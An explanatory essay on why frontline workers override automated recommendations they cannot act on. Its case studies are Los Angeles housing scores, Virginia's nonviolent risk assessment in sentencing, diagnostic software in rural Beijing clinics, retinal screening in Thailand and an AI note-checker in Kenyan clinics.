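# Why frontline staff work around automated recommendations they cannot act on

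## Automated advice, overrides and the means to act

Many organisations use software that recommends what to do about a patient, a defendant, a client or a parcel, and leave staff to carry out the recommendation. The software ranges from scored questionnaires to machine-learning models. Staff often do something else, sometimes because they think the advice is wrong and sometimes because they have no way of following it.

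Housing in Los Angeles shows the second problem. Outreach workers and shelter staff there ask homeless people 35 questions about their housing history, health and risks, and the answers add up to a vulnerability score from 0 to 17. Under the policy described in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), anyone scoring 12 or more should get permanent supportive housing, which is an affordable home with health care and other services. A caseworker whose client scores 14 therefore has a clear recommendation but very probably no home to offer. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) reports 22,266 permanent units, most of them already occupied, and more than 75,000 homeless people in January 2024.

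The survey has many critics. White clients tended to score higher than others, and its creators never meant it for matching people to homes. The local homelessness authority now uses the score to test eligibility and no longer ranks people by it. But the dispute is about who should get housing first, and settling it would not give the caseworker a home to offer a client who plainly needs one.

### The terms

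A *recommendation* is any system output that proposes or implies an action for a person to take. This includes pop-up alerts in a hospital record, and risk scores if someone has tied them to an action, as Los Angeles did with its threshold of 12. *Frontline staff* are the people who deal directly with the patient, client, case or goods and would have to carry out the recommendation. A process has a *human in the loop* when a person must accept, change or reject the recommendation before it takes effect.

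A recommendation is *actionable* if the person who receives it can carry it out with the resources, authority, time and information they have at that moment. Research on "algorithmic recourse", which examines what a person could change after an unfavourable automated decision, formalises a similar idea. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) argues that advice on what to change must be feasible within that individual's constraints. It separates hard constraints, which cover what the person cannot change, from soft ones, which reflect how difficult the person finds one change compared with another. For staff, the lack of an available flat is a hard constraint, while the lack of a spare half-hour is usually a soft one, since a nurse can often take the time from another patient. Whether staff were unable to follow a recommendation is therefore partly a matter of degree.

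An *override* is a decision that departs from the recommendation, whether or not the system records it, and *adherence* is the share of recommendations that staff carry out. A *workaround* is a way of getting the job done by bypassing or misleading the system, such as switching it off or entering false data. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), in its survey of earlier research, mentions warehouse workers who appear to comply while playing "work games" that subvert the metrics. Where that happens, high recorded adherence can be weak evidence that staff are following the recommendations.

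### Why organisations keep a person in the loop

Organisations need staff to carry out automated recommendations. Software can propose an antibiotic or a tenancy, but somebody has to give the drug or hand over the keys. Organisations also want a person who can notice what the data leave out. In Los Angeles, the matcher, who pairs clients with vacant units, could discuss a case with the caseworker and conclude that the client's vulnerability score was wrong. Finally, organisations want someone to answer for the decision. The 13 housing policymakers whom Johnston and colleagues interviewed welcomed the idea of an AI matching tool, provided human decision-makers worked alongside it.

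This kind of accountability requires more than having a person present. Xie, Liu and He (2026) argue in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* that a hospital must decide who checks an AI output, how thoroughly they check it, how staff record and escalate corrections, and how the hospital monitors performance across patients and shifts. Otherwise, they write, "verification becomes invisible work assigned to bedside nurses."

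Being able to correct a recommendation also doesn't give staff the means to carry it out. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examines a US county where an algorithm scores homeless applicants from 1 to 10. The algorithm uses government records to predict three outcomes over the next 12 months: more than four emergency room visits, a mental health inpatient stay, and a jail booking. A county worker who thinks the score misses something can run a second assessment based on the applicant's own answers. If that score also looks wrong, the worker can file a request for priority, though this is rare. These are sensible safeguards against a bad score, but they can only change an applicant's place on a waiting list. The homes that fall vacant serve fewer than half of the people who need one, a shortfall of more than a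 thousand people a year.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), a research review, is the source of the standard vocabulary for what goes wrong between people and automation. *Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which leads people to monitor the machine poorly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect of automation that would have helped. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance and leave the operator with whatever tasks remain.

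*Automation bias* is a form of misuse in which people follow automated advice, or miss what the system misses, because they don't check enough. In 1995 the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for about a day before it ran aground. Disuse is the opposite error. In the 1980s some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. A manager who reacts to disuse by pressing staff to comply risks producing automation bias, and one who keeps telling staff to be sceptical risks producing disuse.

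Lack of time can contribute to either error. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. A rushed nurse may accept an alert without checking it, or dismiss one without reading it.

Operators can make the errors of misuse and disuse only when they have a choice. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) attributes these errors partly to operators who fail to recognise that they can choose between the automated and manual methods, and to operators who misjudge how useful each would be. The Los Angeles caseworker has done neither. She did not neglect anything that would have helped, so her override is not disuse, and training her to trust the score would achieve nothing.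 If her case fits anywhere in Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 scheme, it is under abuse, because the people who could have foreseen the problem were those who attached a housing recommendation to a score without having the housing to offer. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote misuse and disuse, so staff who receive enough advice they cannot follow may also start to neglect advice they could follow.

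### Five obstacles to following advice

Staff may be unable to act on a recommendation because the recommended resource does not exist or is already taken. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) finds that algorithms across the field tend to rank who should come first without fully considering which services are available or which ones the client needs.

Some recommendations reach people who lack the authority to act on them, or who are the wrong people to do so. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that asks for a check of a newly admitted patient's home medicines. It sometimes fires when an outpatient clinician, who is not treating the patient in hospital, opens the record. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*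 (Khan and Schnipper, 2026), a clinician in Boston complained about alerts that required a doctor's order for antiseptic wipes, a low-risk item that nurses could have ordered themselves if the hospital had allowed it.

Staff have time to deal properly with only a limited number of recommendations in a given period, and a system can easily exceed this *capacity*. Sometimes the advice does not arrive at all. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) cites a tool that generated medical histories for clinicians, who rarely saw them because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver the pages.

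*The prediction may not match the decision.* A forecast of who is in danger does not show what to do about it. Reinmund and colleagues observed an English social welfare organisation using machine learning in a programme to prevent falls among older people. To decide which services to offer, those involved looked at the factors that weighed most in each prediction, but found that no one could act on them. The prediction can also cover the wrong period. For example, a child-welfare worker has to judge immediate danger, but the tool predicts whether the family will come back to the agency's attention much later. Reinmund and colleagues trace many such mismatches to an early stage of design, when managers choose what to predict based on priorities such as long-term savings.

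*Facts the system lacks.* The homelessness review describes a database in which one person's record could represent a whole family. Caseworkers struggled to justify giving such a family a home with several bedrooms, because the record did not list the other family members.

Disagreeing with a recommendation is different from being unable to act on it. A doctor may have the drug, the authority, the time and all the relevant facts, and still judge the recommended treatment wrong. Disagreement can also extend to the system's purpose. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that frontline decision-makers who reject a reform's goals may ignore the tool that comes with it. Distrust differs from disagreement because it concerns the source of the advice, so a person who distrusts a system will discount its next output too, whatever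 the case.

One way to tell these apart is to imagine supplying what is missing. If the caseworker had a vacant flat, she would no longer need to override the recommendation. Another hour would not change the dissenting doctor's prescription, and a colleague who distrusts the system would want to see a better track record first. Missing facts are the hardest to classify, because a caseworker who refuses a one-bedroom flat because she knows the family has three children does, in a sense, disagree with the system. But a sound system would change its recommendation once the children were entered in the database, whereas in a true disagreement the worker and the system are already using the same facts.

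### What an override rate leaves out

Organisations commonly track how often staff override automated advice. A high rate does not reliably show that staff are stubborn or careless, though many organisations read it that way. Suppose, for example, that a hospital screens 1,000 patients for a condition that 2% of them have. The alert has a *sensitivity* of 80%, so it fires for 80% of the ill patients, and a *specificity* of 90%, so it wrongly fires for 10% of the well ones.

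| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Well | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

The *positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are correct, here 16 ÷ 114, or about 14%. Six alerts in seven are false because the base rate is low, so 10% of the many well patients outnumber 80% of the few ill ones. If 20% of the patients were ill, the same alert would produce 160 true and 80 false alarms, and its predictive value would be 67%. Parasuraman and Riley blamed much disuse on designers who forget the base rate when they set the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases. Seeing many alerts of little use also causes *alert fatigue*, a decline in attention. Experimenters have studied how false alarms change what people rely on.

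Three hypothetical wards each receive these 114 alerts, 16 of which are for patients who are really ill, and each ward overrides 98 of them, a rate of 86%. Staff on the first ward examine every patient and dismiss exactly the 98 false alarms. Staff on the second dismiss alerts at random and, on average, miss about 14 of the 16 ill patients. Staff on the third believe every alert but have enough nurses to respond to only the first 16, so they also miss about 14 ill patients. The second and third wards miss about the same number of ill patients, but better habits would fix the problem only on the second. The override rate does not distinguish between any of the three wards.

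A member of the information systems staff gave Khan and Schnipper a common benchmark: an alert that clinicians accept even 20% of the time is really good. For the alert in the table, 20% acceptance would mean acting on about 23 patients, at least seven of whom are well.

The override rate itself may also be wrong. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* counts any identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. The researchers had once counted an override whenever the log showed an unchanged order, but they noticed that many doctors who seemed to accept an alert then prescribed the same thing again.

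Asking staff for their reasons helps, when staff give them. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues, 2026) examined alerts at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, that urged clinicians to ease off diabetes drugs for patients aged 75 and over. A randomised trial had found that the alerts and their companion tools made no significant difference to treatment. Clinicians disagreed with the guideline in 308 comments, complained in 203 that the alert did not fit the workflow or had reached the wrong person, and cited the patient's wishes in 69. A single override rate for these nine closely related alerts would not have separated disagreement from practical obstacles. The odds that clinicians acted were also about 32% lower when other alerts fired during the same visit, which hints at a shortage of time or attention that few people would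 bother to write down.

Those comments cover 764 of 66,634 alerts, or about 1.1%, and the people who type a complaint are unlikely to be typical. A comment also can't establish that its writer was right. The 308 objections to the guideline may have spared some patients a harmful change and left others on too much medication. Only a review of the patients' records or later outcomes could show which patients were helped and which were harmed.

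## Sentencing in Virginia: advice to divert offenders where programmes are scarce

Judges have far more authority than housing caseworkers, but they can still lack a programme to send an offender to. Since 2002, courts across Virginia have used a points system to identify drug and property offenders with a low risk of reoffending and recommend that they stay out of prison. Judges have usually followed fewer than half of these recommendations. Many say their areas lack the treatment programmes they would need to follow the advice. Virginia keeps detailed sentencing records, so researchers have been able to test that explanation and look for others.

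### How an offender comes to be recommended

In 1994 Virginia's legislature abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime, which threatened to overfill the prisons. To make room, legislators wanted to send fewer nonviolent offenders to prison. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) says they asked the commission, a new agency of the state's courts, whether a statistical instrument could select the lowest-risk 25% of drug and property offenders bound for incarceration. The commission piloted one in 1997 and introduced the Nonviolent Risk Assessment statewide in July 2002.

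The assessment covers people convicted of a drug offence, larceny (theft) or fraud, but only if the state's voluntary sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. It excludes anyone with a current or past conviction for a violent felony, anyone who distributed an ounce or more of cocaine, and anyone whose crime carries a mandatory minimum term.

A probation officer or prosecutor fills in a worksheet and adds up the points. For larceny, *Assessing Risk* (2019) lists five factors: age at the time of the offence, gender, prior adult felony convictions, prior adult incarcerations, and whether the offender was already under legal restraint, such as probation. Age can weigh heavily. In the version that courts used until 2013, being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more prior incarcerations added nine, according to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac,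 2019).

The commission set the cutoff at the score that would divert 25% of offenders from prison if judges followed the advice consistently. When an offender scores below it, the worksheet's cover page has a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", directly under the ordinary guideline sentence. The ordinary sentence is the only recommendation for offenders who score above the cutoff.

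For a person facing state prison (a term of more than 12 months), an "alternative" can be probation or a shorter stay in a local jail. For a person facing jail, it means a sentence without custody. The tick does not specify a programme, so the court has to find one.

The instrument separates groups of offenders better than it separates individuals. The National Center for State Courts' evaluation of the pilot, *Risk Assessment A New Approach to Sentencing Non Violent Offenders*, found the instrument effective at identifying good candidates for diversion. In the commission's later research, 12% of the drug offenders rated low risk had a new felony conviction within three years of release, against 44% of those rated higher. The figures for property offenders were 19% and 38%. But Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) puts the accuracy of the pre-2013 version at 0.579. This is the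 probability that a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, so 0.5 would be no better than chance. A machine-learning model with many more inputs reached only 0.591, which suggests that the crude points were not the main weakness. Reoffending is hard to predict among people with such similar records, so a judge has some reason to doubt a particular score.

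### What judges did, and the reason they gave

In fiscal year 2016, according to *Assessing Risk*, 7,416 offenders had a completed assessment and 46% of them scored as low risk. Of these low-risk offenders, 42% received an alternative sentence. That share ranged from 22% to 67% among judicial circuits with at least 40 cases, and from 7% to 85% among 99 judges.

Judges also gave alternatives to 941 people who had scored above the cutoff. On these figures, about four in ten alternative sentences went to offenders the instrument had not recommended for one. If places were scarce, judges were not reserving them for the people with the lowest scores.

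*Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing* reports on a survey mailed to every circuit judge in Virginia, of whom 85, or 53%, replied. Seventy per cent of respondents rated local treatment resources, such as outpatient drug or mental health programmes, as "less than adequate", and another 5% called them "virtually non-existent". One judge wrote that before anyone could assess compliance, "bona fide alternative programs must first exist." Another said that several counties in the circuit had no inpatient treatment. A strong majority nevertheless agreed with the idea behind the instrument, that sentencing should take the risk of reoffending into account.

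Judges can also more comfortably cite a shortage of programmes than a preference for prison, so their answers need some corroboration. In the survey and follow-up interviews, 12% of judges were uneasy with risk assessment itself or preferred their own judgement, and one compared the worksheets to consulting a psychic. Stevenson and Doleac cite a survey finding that 38% of judges rely primarily on judicial experience.

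### Testing the resource explanation

If a shortage of programmes stops judges from following the advice to divert offenders, judges with more treatment nearby should follow it more often. Virginia's circuits allow this comparison because some have much more treatment available than others. *Assessing Risk* measured the difference using data from the 40 local boards that oversee public mental health and addiction services. Its measures, which included the share of the population receiving services, total capacity and spending per head, gave very similar results.

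The analysis excluded sentences that only replaced state prison with local jail. Judges' likelihood of imposing a non-jail alternative rose from 44% in the areas with the fewest resources to 71% in those with the most. The judges had predicted an increase.

The percentages probably describe only the low-risk offenders who received some alternative. They cannot describe all low-risk offenders, because they start at 44% and rise, while only 42% of low-risk offenders received any alternative, including jail. Jail formed part of 48% of diverted offenders' sentences that year, which would fit this reading. If so, the availability of local treatment strongly affects which alternative a judge chooses, but the test is weaker evidence about why judges reject the recommendation altogether.

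The result is also a correlation. Nobody assigned treatment programmes to circuits at random, and places that pay for treatment may differ in other ways. Their voters may be more sympathetic to drug users and elect prosecutors who share that view. Their courts may hear less serious cases. Sentencing could also affect the measure of treatment availability, since one of the measures counts people who receive services, and judges who sentence more offenders to treatment raise that count. Following the same circuits before and after a new programme opened would be a better test.

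Two other features of the data suggest that resources are only part of the explanation. First, judges differ more from one another than circuits do. Some of this variation is chance, because one judge sentences fewer people than a whole circuit, and some may come from differences in services between counties in the same circuit. Even so, judges who share programmes may use them differently.

Most alternatives to incarceration do not require a treatment place. In 2016, 86% of diverted offenders received supervised probation, and only 20% received community treatment for substance abuse. A judge with no clinic nearby could usually still have ordered probation. She may believe that probation without treatment will fail, and for an offender with a serious addiction she may be right. In that case, both the lack of a clinic and her own judgement contribute to her decision to override the recommendation.

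Because of plea agreements, the judge may not have chosen the sentence. About 90% of guideline cases in 2025 ended in guilty pleas. In some of these, the prosecution and defence agree on the exact sentence. Stevenson and Doleac describe such agreements as common, though they had only anecdotal evidence. A judge who rejects one must hand the case to a colleague. Prosecutors can see the risk score while they negotiate, so if few low-risk offenders in a circuit avoid prison, the reason may be tough prosecutors. In that case, a new treatment centre would help only if it changed what they were willing to offer.

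### Leniency towards the young

Stevenson and Doleac offer a rival account, in which judges depart from the instrument because they have aims other than preventing crime. They first checked whether the recommendation affected sentences, using a method called *regression discontinuity*. A defendant one point below the cutoff is recommended for diversion and a defendant one point above is not, but the two are otherwise much alike, so if sentences jump at exactly that score, the recommendation is probably the cause. The method would fail if officials adjusted scores to get the result they wanted. The researchers found no sign of this, as age, criminal record and guideline sentence all changed smoothly across the cutoff.

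Defendants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and their sentences were about 23% longer. In this early period, judges diverted 44% of the people recommended for diversion. This adherence rate overstates the instrument's influence, because judges also diverted 16% of the people who had no recommendation, and many low-risk offenders would presumably have avoided prison anyway.

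To find the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac used a *difference-in-differences* design. They measured how sentences for eligible offenders changed after July 2002, then subtracted the change for offenders whom the assessment did not cover. This removes the effect of any general shift in sentencing, provided the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. They found no net change in the chance of incarceration or the length of sentences. Judges had apparently treated the lack of a recommendation for diversion as a reason to be harsher, which offset their leniency towards offenders who had one.

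Crime did not detectably fall, although imprisoning higher-risk people in place of lower-risk ones should still have reduced it. The 2019 paper finds a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years, and the estimate in the 2023 appendix is slightly smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Age seems to be much of the reason. Young people reoffend more, so they score high, but judges have long regarded them as less culpable. Among defendants with the same risk score and the same guideline sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23. Their sentences were also roughly 23% shorter. If judges had followed the instrument fully, the incarceration rate of under-23s would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. The actual relative rise was 4 points.

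This leniency towards the young mainly explains why judges spare some offenders whom the instrument rates as high risk. It does not explain why so many low-risk offenders went to prison, since judges were more lenient to the young on both sides of the cutoff. Scarce programmes and sympathy for the young can therefore both lead judges to override the instrument, but they call for different responses. More treatment places might help a judge who wants to divert a 40-year-old addict, but would not persuade her to imprison a 20-year-old whom she considers immature.

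Whether the overrides did good depends partly on how one weighs liberty against crime. The 2024 journal version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* concludes that strict adherence would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young. In the appendix's simulations, incarceration among eligible offenders falls by about 19 percentage points if every offender recommended for diversion avoids custody, but by only seven if those who would have gone to prison get 12 months in jail instead.

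Defendants just below the cutoff, who were recommended for diversion, were 8 percentage points more likely than those just above it to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing, in part because fewer of them were locked up. Judges' discretion also disadvantaged Black defendants, whose sentences were about 12% longer than those of other defendants when the risk score, guideline sentence and judge were held constant.

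The instrument's influence also faded. The jump at the cutoff was largest in the first two years and afterwards was often too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk offenders whom judges diverted fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges may have tried the scores and found them unhelpful, or may have stopped paying attention to them once the training ended and the novelty wore off.

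### Low adherence without a treatment shortage

In Kentucky, judges resisted a recommendation that needed much less from local services. A bail reform there made release without a money payment the default for defendants whom a risk tool rated low or moderate. *Roadblock to Reform* (Stevenson and Doleac, American Constitution Society, 2018) reports that the release rate for these defendants rose by 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed the tool. The median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time.

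Defendants can go home before trial without a place on a drug programme, so a shortage of treatment is a poor explanation for Kentucky's figures. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, finds that lenient recommendations there widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants, even among those with identical risk scores, because some decision-makers followed the advice more than others. In Pennsylvania, judges overwhelmingly ignore the state's sentencing instrument, and *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) argues that distrust of the tool cannot explain this.

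### How Virginia counts agreement

In the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, Virginia's commission received assessments for 4,225 eligible offenders. The instrument recommended an alternative for 49% of them, and judges gave one to 49.3% of that group, up from 42% in 2016. The number of assessed cases has fallen by more than 40% since then, so the increase may reflect a different mix of defendants rather than better programmes. The commission notes that intermediate punishments are still not uniformly available across the state.

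Together, these rates mean that about 24% of all assessed offenders were recommended for an alternative and got one. That is close to the legislature's original 25% target, even though judges declined half the recommendations. But about a third of these diverted offenders went to jail instead of prison, so the figure overstates how many people stayed out of custody.

The commission also publishes a "concurrence" rate, the share of cases in which the judge agreed with the guidelines. For offenders eligible for the risk assessment, the rate was 88.4% even though judges declined half the recommendations, because of what the commission counts as agreement.

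| Sentence imposed, fiscal year 2025 | Share of assessed offenders | Counts as agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended alternative | 24.3% | Yes |
| Within the ordinary guideline range | 64.1% | Yes |
| Below the guidelines | 6.6% | No |
| Above the guidelines | 5.0% | No |

When the instrument recommends an alternative, the judge can choose either the alternative or the ordinary term, and the commission records agreement in both cases. A judge who ignored every recommendation for an alternative and always imposed the guideline prison sentence would have an agreement rate of 100%. The 64.1% includes many offenders above the cutoff, for whom the ordinary range was the only recommendation. But about a quarter of all assessed offenders were recommended for an alternative and did not receive it. If the commission counted all of them as departures, the agreement rate would drop to between 64%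 and 75%, depending on how many already count as departures for another reason.

This way of counting compliance is reasonable as a reflection of the law, which lets judges choose, but it is a poor measure of whether anyone uses the risk assessment. It also weakens judges' incentive to divert offenders. Since 2009, legislators have formally considered judges' compliance with the guidelines when reappointing them, but a judge can have a perfect record without diverting any low-risk offenders.

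The counting rule also limits what the state can learn about why offenders don't get the recommended alternatives. Judges must give a written reason when they depart from the guidelines, but declining an alternative does not count as a departure. Most of the judges surveyed opposed being required to explain such decisions. In 2025, roughly 1,050 offenders were recommended for an alternative but did not get one. Virginia has no systematic record of how many of them missed out because the court had no suitable programme.

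## Diagnostic software in rural and low-resource clinics

Brilliant Doctor, a diagnostic assistant, was introduced in early 2019 to the clinics of Pinggu, a rural part of Beijing. It can prompt a doctor with about 50 questions on a single patient, but the doctors there have only a few minutes for each patient and often lack the tests and drugs that the software recommends.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *"Brilliant AI Doctor" in Rural China*, studied the software about six months after it arrived. They contacted all 18 village clinics, and six agreed to take part. The researchers watched clinicians at work over ten days and interviewed 22 of them. The team had no ties to the developer or the government agency behind the project. But the heads of the clinics helped recruit the participants, so some may have been careful about what they said.

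### What Brilliant Doctor needs and recommends

The software opens in a window beside the patient's electronic record. A doctor can type the symptoms and medical history into the record as usual while the software updates its suggestions. Or she can click through screening questions about symptoms and other topics, such as diet and emotional state. If she then picks one of the suggested diagnoses, the software fills in the record for her.

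The software gives each diagnosis a confidence score. In one example, a heart attack scored 54% and gastritis less than 3%. The software lists recommended laboratory tests, drugs and treatments further down the window. It also warns about risky orders, such as a CT scan for a pregnant woman, and includes a medical search engine and a collection of similar cases from leading hospitals.

### The textbook consultation and the real one

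In a textbook consultation, a doctor asks about the symptoms, reaches a diagnosis and chooses a treatment, recording each step before starting the next. This takes at least ten minutes. The doctors whom Wang and colleagues observed spent two to four minutes on a visit. They typed while the patient talked, and had usually settled on a diagnosis by the time they finished entering the symptoms.

One participant said that a doctor typically saw 75 patients a day. Seeing them all would take twelve and a half hours at ten minutes each, but less than four hours at three minutes each. Other patients crowded into the room and interrupted with questions. The clinics were also short of nurses, who would normally take a patient's temperature, blood pressure and history, so a doctor who wanted to give Brilliant Doctor complete information had to collect much of it herself. The designers had built the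 software around the textbook sequence and meant its click-through questions to save doctors work, but doctors rarely used the questions because they took too long.

Many visits did not require a new diagnosis. Participants estimated that 80% of patients came for a repeat prescription or for a referral to a larger hospital, which patients can get only by visiting their local clinic. Doctors still had to complete a record for these visits but had little use for a list of possible diseases.

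### Missing tests, drugs and authority

The clinics could do blood and urine tests and electrocardiograms, but none had a CT scanner. One doctor described an elderly man with a history of bronchitis who was short of breath after flu. He might have had pneumonia or emphysema, and the software could suggest the tests he needed. The clinic could not do them, so the doctor planned to refer him to a hospital that could. The referral in a sense follows the advice, but anyone who compared the software's suggestions with the clinic's own test orders would count it as an override.

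Regulations barred the clinics from stocking certain drugs, and others ran out. The software had no link to the pharmacy's records, so it recommended drugs that patients could not get there. Doctors kept handwritten lists of what they could prescribe that week. If they prescribed a drug that was unavailable, the pharmacy phoned and asked them to change the prescription. The software also took no account of patients' income or insurance, though many were poor. If an insurer rejected a claim, for example because of excessive antibiotics, the doctor responsible had to pay.

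The clinics' authority to diagnose was limited as well. A doctor who suspected hypertension could record only that the patient had high blood pressure and needed further examination, and then had to refer the patient. So even when the software suggested the right disease and the doctor agreed, she might not be allowed to enter it. A more accurate model would not have changed that. (Hospital sepsis warnings raise a related problem when they reach staff who cannot order treatment.)

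The software had little to offer some clinicians. It had no diagnosis codes or remedies for traditional Chinese medicine, and surgeons found it weak on wounds and fractures.

### Templates and partial entries

Doctors coped by using the software selectively. For repeat prescriptions, they ignored Brilliant Doctor and opened a template they had saved in the record system. When they wanted its advice, they entered only what they had time to type. One doctor tried the click-through questions but had to tick "Not applicable" for questions he had chosen not to ask, because the next page would not open otherwise, and he gave up the feature after using it a couple of times.

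These shortcuts probably made the advice worse, because the software had less information about each patient. It also did not receive laboratory results automatically. Doctors then noticed that the first suggestion was not always right and that confidence scores could be as low as 30%, which gave them even less reason to spend time entering data. Reinmund and colleagues similarly find that tools that create extra data work encourage workarounds across health and social care.

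Some of the resistance had nothing to do with a shortage of time or medicines. Doctors preferred their own way of reasoning to a fixed series of questions, and one felt that the software's designers meant it to replace him. They could not see why certain drug warnings appeared, and they worried about who would be held responsible for a harmful prescription. One found that the software's dosage advice for a prostate drug was narrower than the instructions in the pharmacy. Training might have helped with some of these objections, but most participants had received very little.

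Wang and colleagues did not count how many recommendations doctors followed or check the doctors' diagnoses, so their study cannot show whether patients did better or worse when doctors ignored the software. Ignoring it probably did little harm when a patient needed a repeat prescription. The risk was greater when a patient had a new and unusual illness, which a doctor could easily miss in three minutes.

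Doctors also valued the software most in those cases. Despite their complaints, 18 of 20 participants thought it already helped with some of their work. They used it to check their own diagnoses and to consider diseases they seldom saw. The search engine was popular because the clinics' record systems had no internet connection, and doctors had previously relied on spreadsheets and notes on the wall. One doctor read the similar cases when he had no patients. Several appreciated the warnings about dangerous drug combinations.

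Most of these uses required little typing and no equipment. A doctor in the poorest clinic can act on a warning against prescribing two drugs together, because she only has to leave one out. But she can't act on a recommendation for a CT scan unless she can send the patient somewhere with a scanner.

One of the doctors wanted the software connected to the pharmacy and the laboratory, and expected that people would then use it much more. Another suggested putting it in the lobby so that patients could answer its screening questions while they waited. Wang and colleagues propose speech recognition that would fill in the record from the conversation between doctor and patient. These changes would save time or remove some suggestions the clinics cannot follow, but the clinics would still have no scanner and no authority to diagnose hypertension.

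### Eye screening in Thailand

Nurses in Thailand could easily pass on a recommendation that their patients found hard to carry out. Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness if doctors do not catch it early. Thailand had around 4.5 million diabetes patients and 200 retina specialists, or one for every 22,500 patients, according to *MIT Technology Review*'s article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

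For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics where Google was testing software that reads photographs of the retina. Before the software arrived, nurses took the photographs and emailed those that looked normal, several weeks' worth at a time, to a specialist who usually replied in one or two weeks. Most nurses felt able to recognise an abnormal eye but could not judge how serious the problem was. Several complained that doctors dismissed their assessments, and they hoped the software would back them up.

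Google's software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes with over 90% accuracy, but it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones, a reasonable precaution because blur can hide disease. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. The clinics also had to upload every image, so slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

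Under the original rules, patients whose images were rejected were automatically referred to a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. This frustrated nurses, especially when they saw no sign of disease in the image and thought the trip unnecessary. Some spent time retaking the photograph or editing it to get it accepted. The nurses varied in how well they could read the images, so their frustration does not prove that the referrals were unnecessary. But the rules did lack a step in which someone could look at a doubtful image before the patient had to travel.

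The researchers then changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside patients' medical records and referred only the patients who needed it, as Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. This spared some patients a journey, although they presumably had to wait again for a specialist's opinion.

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the accuracy of deep-learning software on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Patients got their results immediately, and regional specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The software detected 91% of sight-threatening cases and the specialists detected 85%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of patients without sight-threatening disease.

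The study referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, because of eye disease, an unreadable image or poor eyesight. Accuracy figures do not measure how many of them reached a specialist. Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year. If it met that target and referred patients at the same rate, it would make about 850,000 referrals a year, more than 4,000 for each retina specialist. General eye doctors could see many of these patients, but faster screening can still leave patients waiting for an appointment instead of a photograph.

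Google has since expanded the programme beyond Thailand. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* reports that the system has screened more than 200,000 patients worldwide, and Google Research describes partnerships in which patients get a diagnosis in as little as two minutes.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, ran into several of the same obstacles and removed some of them. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year under supervision. Penda's software, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check the officers' notes for mistakes.

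In the first version, launched in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda also found many cases in which they ignored correct advice that they could have followed. This is disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, and unlike much of what happened in Pinggu, it is not explained by a shortage of resources.

The second version, from January 2025, checks the notes automatically whenever the clinician moves on from a finished section. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell means there is advice the clinician can choose to read. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but doesn't have to change her decision.

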